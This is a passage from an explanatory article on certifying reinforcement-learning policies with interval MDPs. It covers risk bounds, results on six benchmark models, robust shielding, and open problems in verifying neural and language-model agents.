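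A more direct argument brings the risk back to about 0.0152. If step 3 were repeated in a new environment with the same number of runs, then, with 99% confidence, the new lower bound would fall below the lowest of the 300 old ones with probability at most 0.0152. An environment in which the policy performs worse than certified would produce such a low bound with probability at least 1 − γ. The risk is therefore at most 0.0152/(1 − γ). Even γ = 0.01 would raise it only to 0.0154, so the intervals in each environment could be narrower than those in the paper.

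### Three numbers in one guarantee

For the drone, the certified performance is 0.710, the risk bound is 0.027 and the confidence is 99%. The 0.710 refers to runs within one environment, the 0.027 to the draw of a new environment, and the 99% to the data, meaning the sampled environments and the runs recorded in them. The first two both describe future chance events, so they can be combined into one probability. With 99% confidence, a single flight on a new day succeeds with probability at least (1 − 0.027) · 0.710 ≈ 0.69. The guarantee puts no limit on how badly the policy can do in the remaining 2.7% of environments.

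Future environments must also come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If the engineer draws only summer days, the risk bound does not apply in winter.

### Results on six models

Schnitzer and colleagues drew 300 training and 300 verification environments for most models, with up to a million runs in each. For FireWire, a protocol that decides which of two devices is in charge, they used 150 verification environments. They estimated the actual risk on 1,000 new environments. In the table, the worst true value is the policy's exact performance in the worst sampled environment, which is not available to the method. Lower values are better for the last two models, so their certified values are upper bounds.

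| Model and quantity | States | Worst true value | Certified value | Risk bound | Observed risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone, probability of success | 4,096 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft, probability of no collision | 303 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Vehicle, probability of success | 411 | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Betting game, expected coins | 480 | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
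| Chain, expected steps | 7 | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| FireWire, probability of completion | 80,980 | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.055 | 0.004 |

The certified values are within about 1% of the true ones. The observed risks are plausible, since a new environment is worse than the worst of 300 about once in 301 draws. An engineer who finds the worst environments too unusual to plan for can choose in advance how many of them to discard. Discarding five raises the risk bound from 0.027 to 0.052, and discarding ten raises it to 0.075. The drone's observed risk rises to 0.023 with five discarded and to 0.057 with ten.

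This precision took a great deal of data. In the drone example, where each new environment is a new day outdoors, collecting that much would take a million flights on each of 600 days, which is impractical. A simulator can supply that many runs, but then the guarantee covers only simulated weather and flight. The results also rely on pooling the counts of transitions known to share a probability, and on Wilson intervals with continuity correction, which have the coverage problem described in the section on intervals.

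The guarantee does not depend on how the policy was found, and the team compared two ways of finding it. The first merges the training IMDPs by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each transition, then computes the best policy for the merged model. The training IMDPs need no guarantee, so any method of computing their intervals works. The second is a form of reinforcement learning that maximizes performance in the worst training environment.

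Merging gave the better policy on five of the six models. On the vehicle model, the trained policy had a certified success probability of only 0.0002. Training did better on the chain, with 128 expected steps against 487 for merging. In that model, one action moves the system forward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and a failure sends it back to the start. If a fair coin decides between the actions, the system moves forward half the time whatever p is, so six forward moves in a row take 126 steps on average. The trained policy probably learned something close to this, while merging produces only policies that make one fixed choice per state.

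### Neural-network policies

A neural network that reads only the current state of a finite model can be certified like any other policy. The engineer evaluates the network once in every state, records its choices in a table and computes the robust value as before. The FireWire model would need only 80,980 evaluations. The policies trained in the 2025 experiments were tables of this kind and involved no network. A recurrent network is harder to certify because it carries a memory from step to step, and the solver would have to track every memory state that a run could produce.

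Shields make learned intervals usable with larger networks. A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe choices, so its guarantee holds whatever the network has learned. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from a learned IMDP. The shield starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of a violation. At each step, it allows only probability distributions over actions that keep the expected remaining budget no larger than the current budget, even under the worst transition probabilities within the intervals.

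Suppose the robot at the crossing may also wait in s forever, and the permitted crash probability is 0.05. With Hoeffding intervals, one try of "cross" could crash with probability as high as 0.099. The shield therefore lets the robot try once with probability at most 0.05/0.099, or about one half, after which it has to wait. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, this limit rises to 0.72. Tighter intervals make the shield less restrictive, so better data would too.

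The team trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair from a simulator and set the confidence to 95%. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. The interval-based shields met it, but the agents earned lower rewards when data were scarce, and on one version of Pacman the smallest samples were too small to build a shield. Each safety estimate used only 15 episodes per trained agent, so the assurance comes mainly from the proof.

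The shield needs a finite set of states only for the part of the system that matters for safety. The agent may receive much more information, such as a camera image, while the shield uses only the cell the robot is in. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses interval models while the agent learns, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the interval model from a fixed data set.

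Other methods derive the guarantee from runs of the policy instead of from the intervals. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) computes a policy from an IMDP built on part of the data and adds trajectories to that part until the policy succeeds on all the remaining ones. This guarantee does not require a correct model of the whole system.

Schnitzer and colleagues dropped the IMDP in their 2026 work on multi-task learning. They certified networks that control simulated running robots of varying mass and size, and a recurrent network that follows temporal-logic instructions. They used 50 to 200 tasks, with 100 to 1,000 runs each. On a grid world where both methods apply, the bounds computed without an IMDP were tighter than the IMDP bounds from the same data, and the difference grew on a larger grid. They left the transfer from simulation to reality for future work.

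In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) find that the most mature tools for neural policies check a single decision at a time. Methods that follow a policy over many steps soon have too many states to check, and most assume that the dynamics are known. The survey lists recurrent networks, transformers (the architecture behind large language models) and rare events over long runs as open problems.

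The 2025 and 2026 experiments did not include an agent built on a large language model. The state of such an agent includes all the text so far and every file or service it can change, so the same state almost never recurs and the counts stay near zero. Grouping states into a few stages, such as "tests pass" or "waiting for approval", would produce usable counts. But the next stage would then depend on details that the grouping leaves out, as happened with the robot that had slid off the track.
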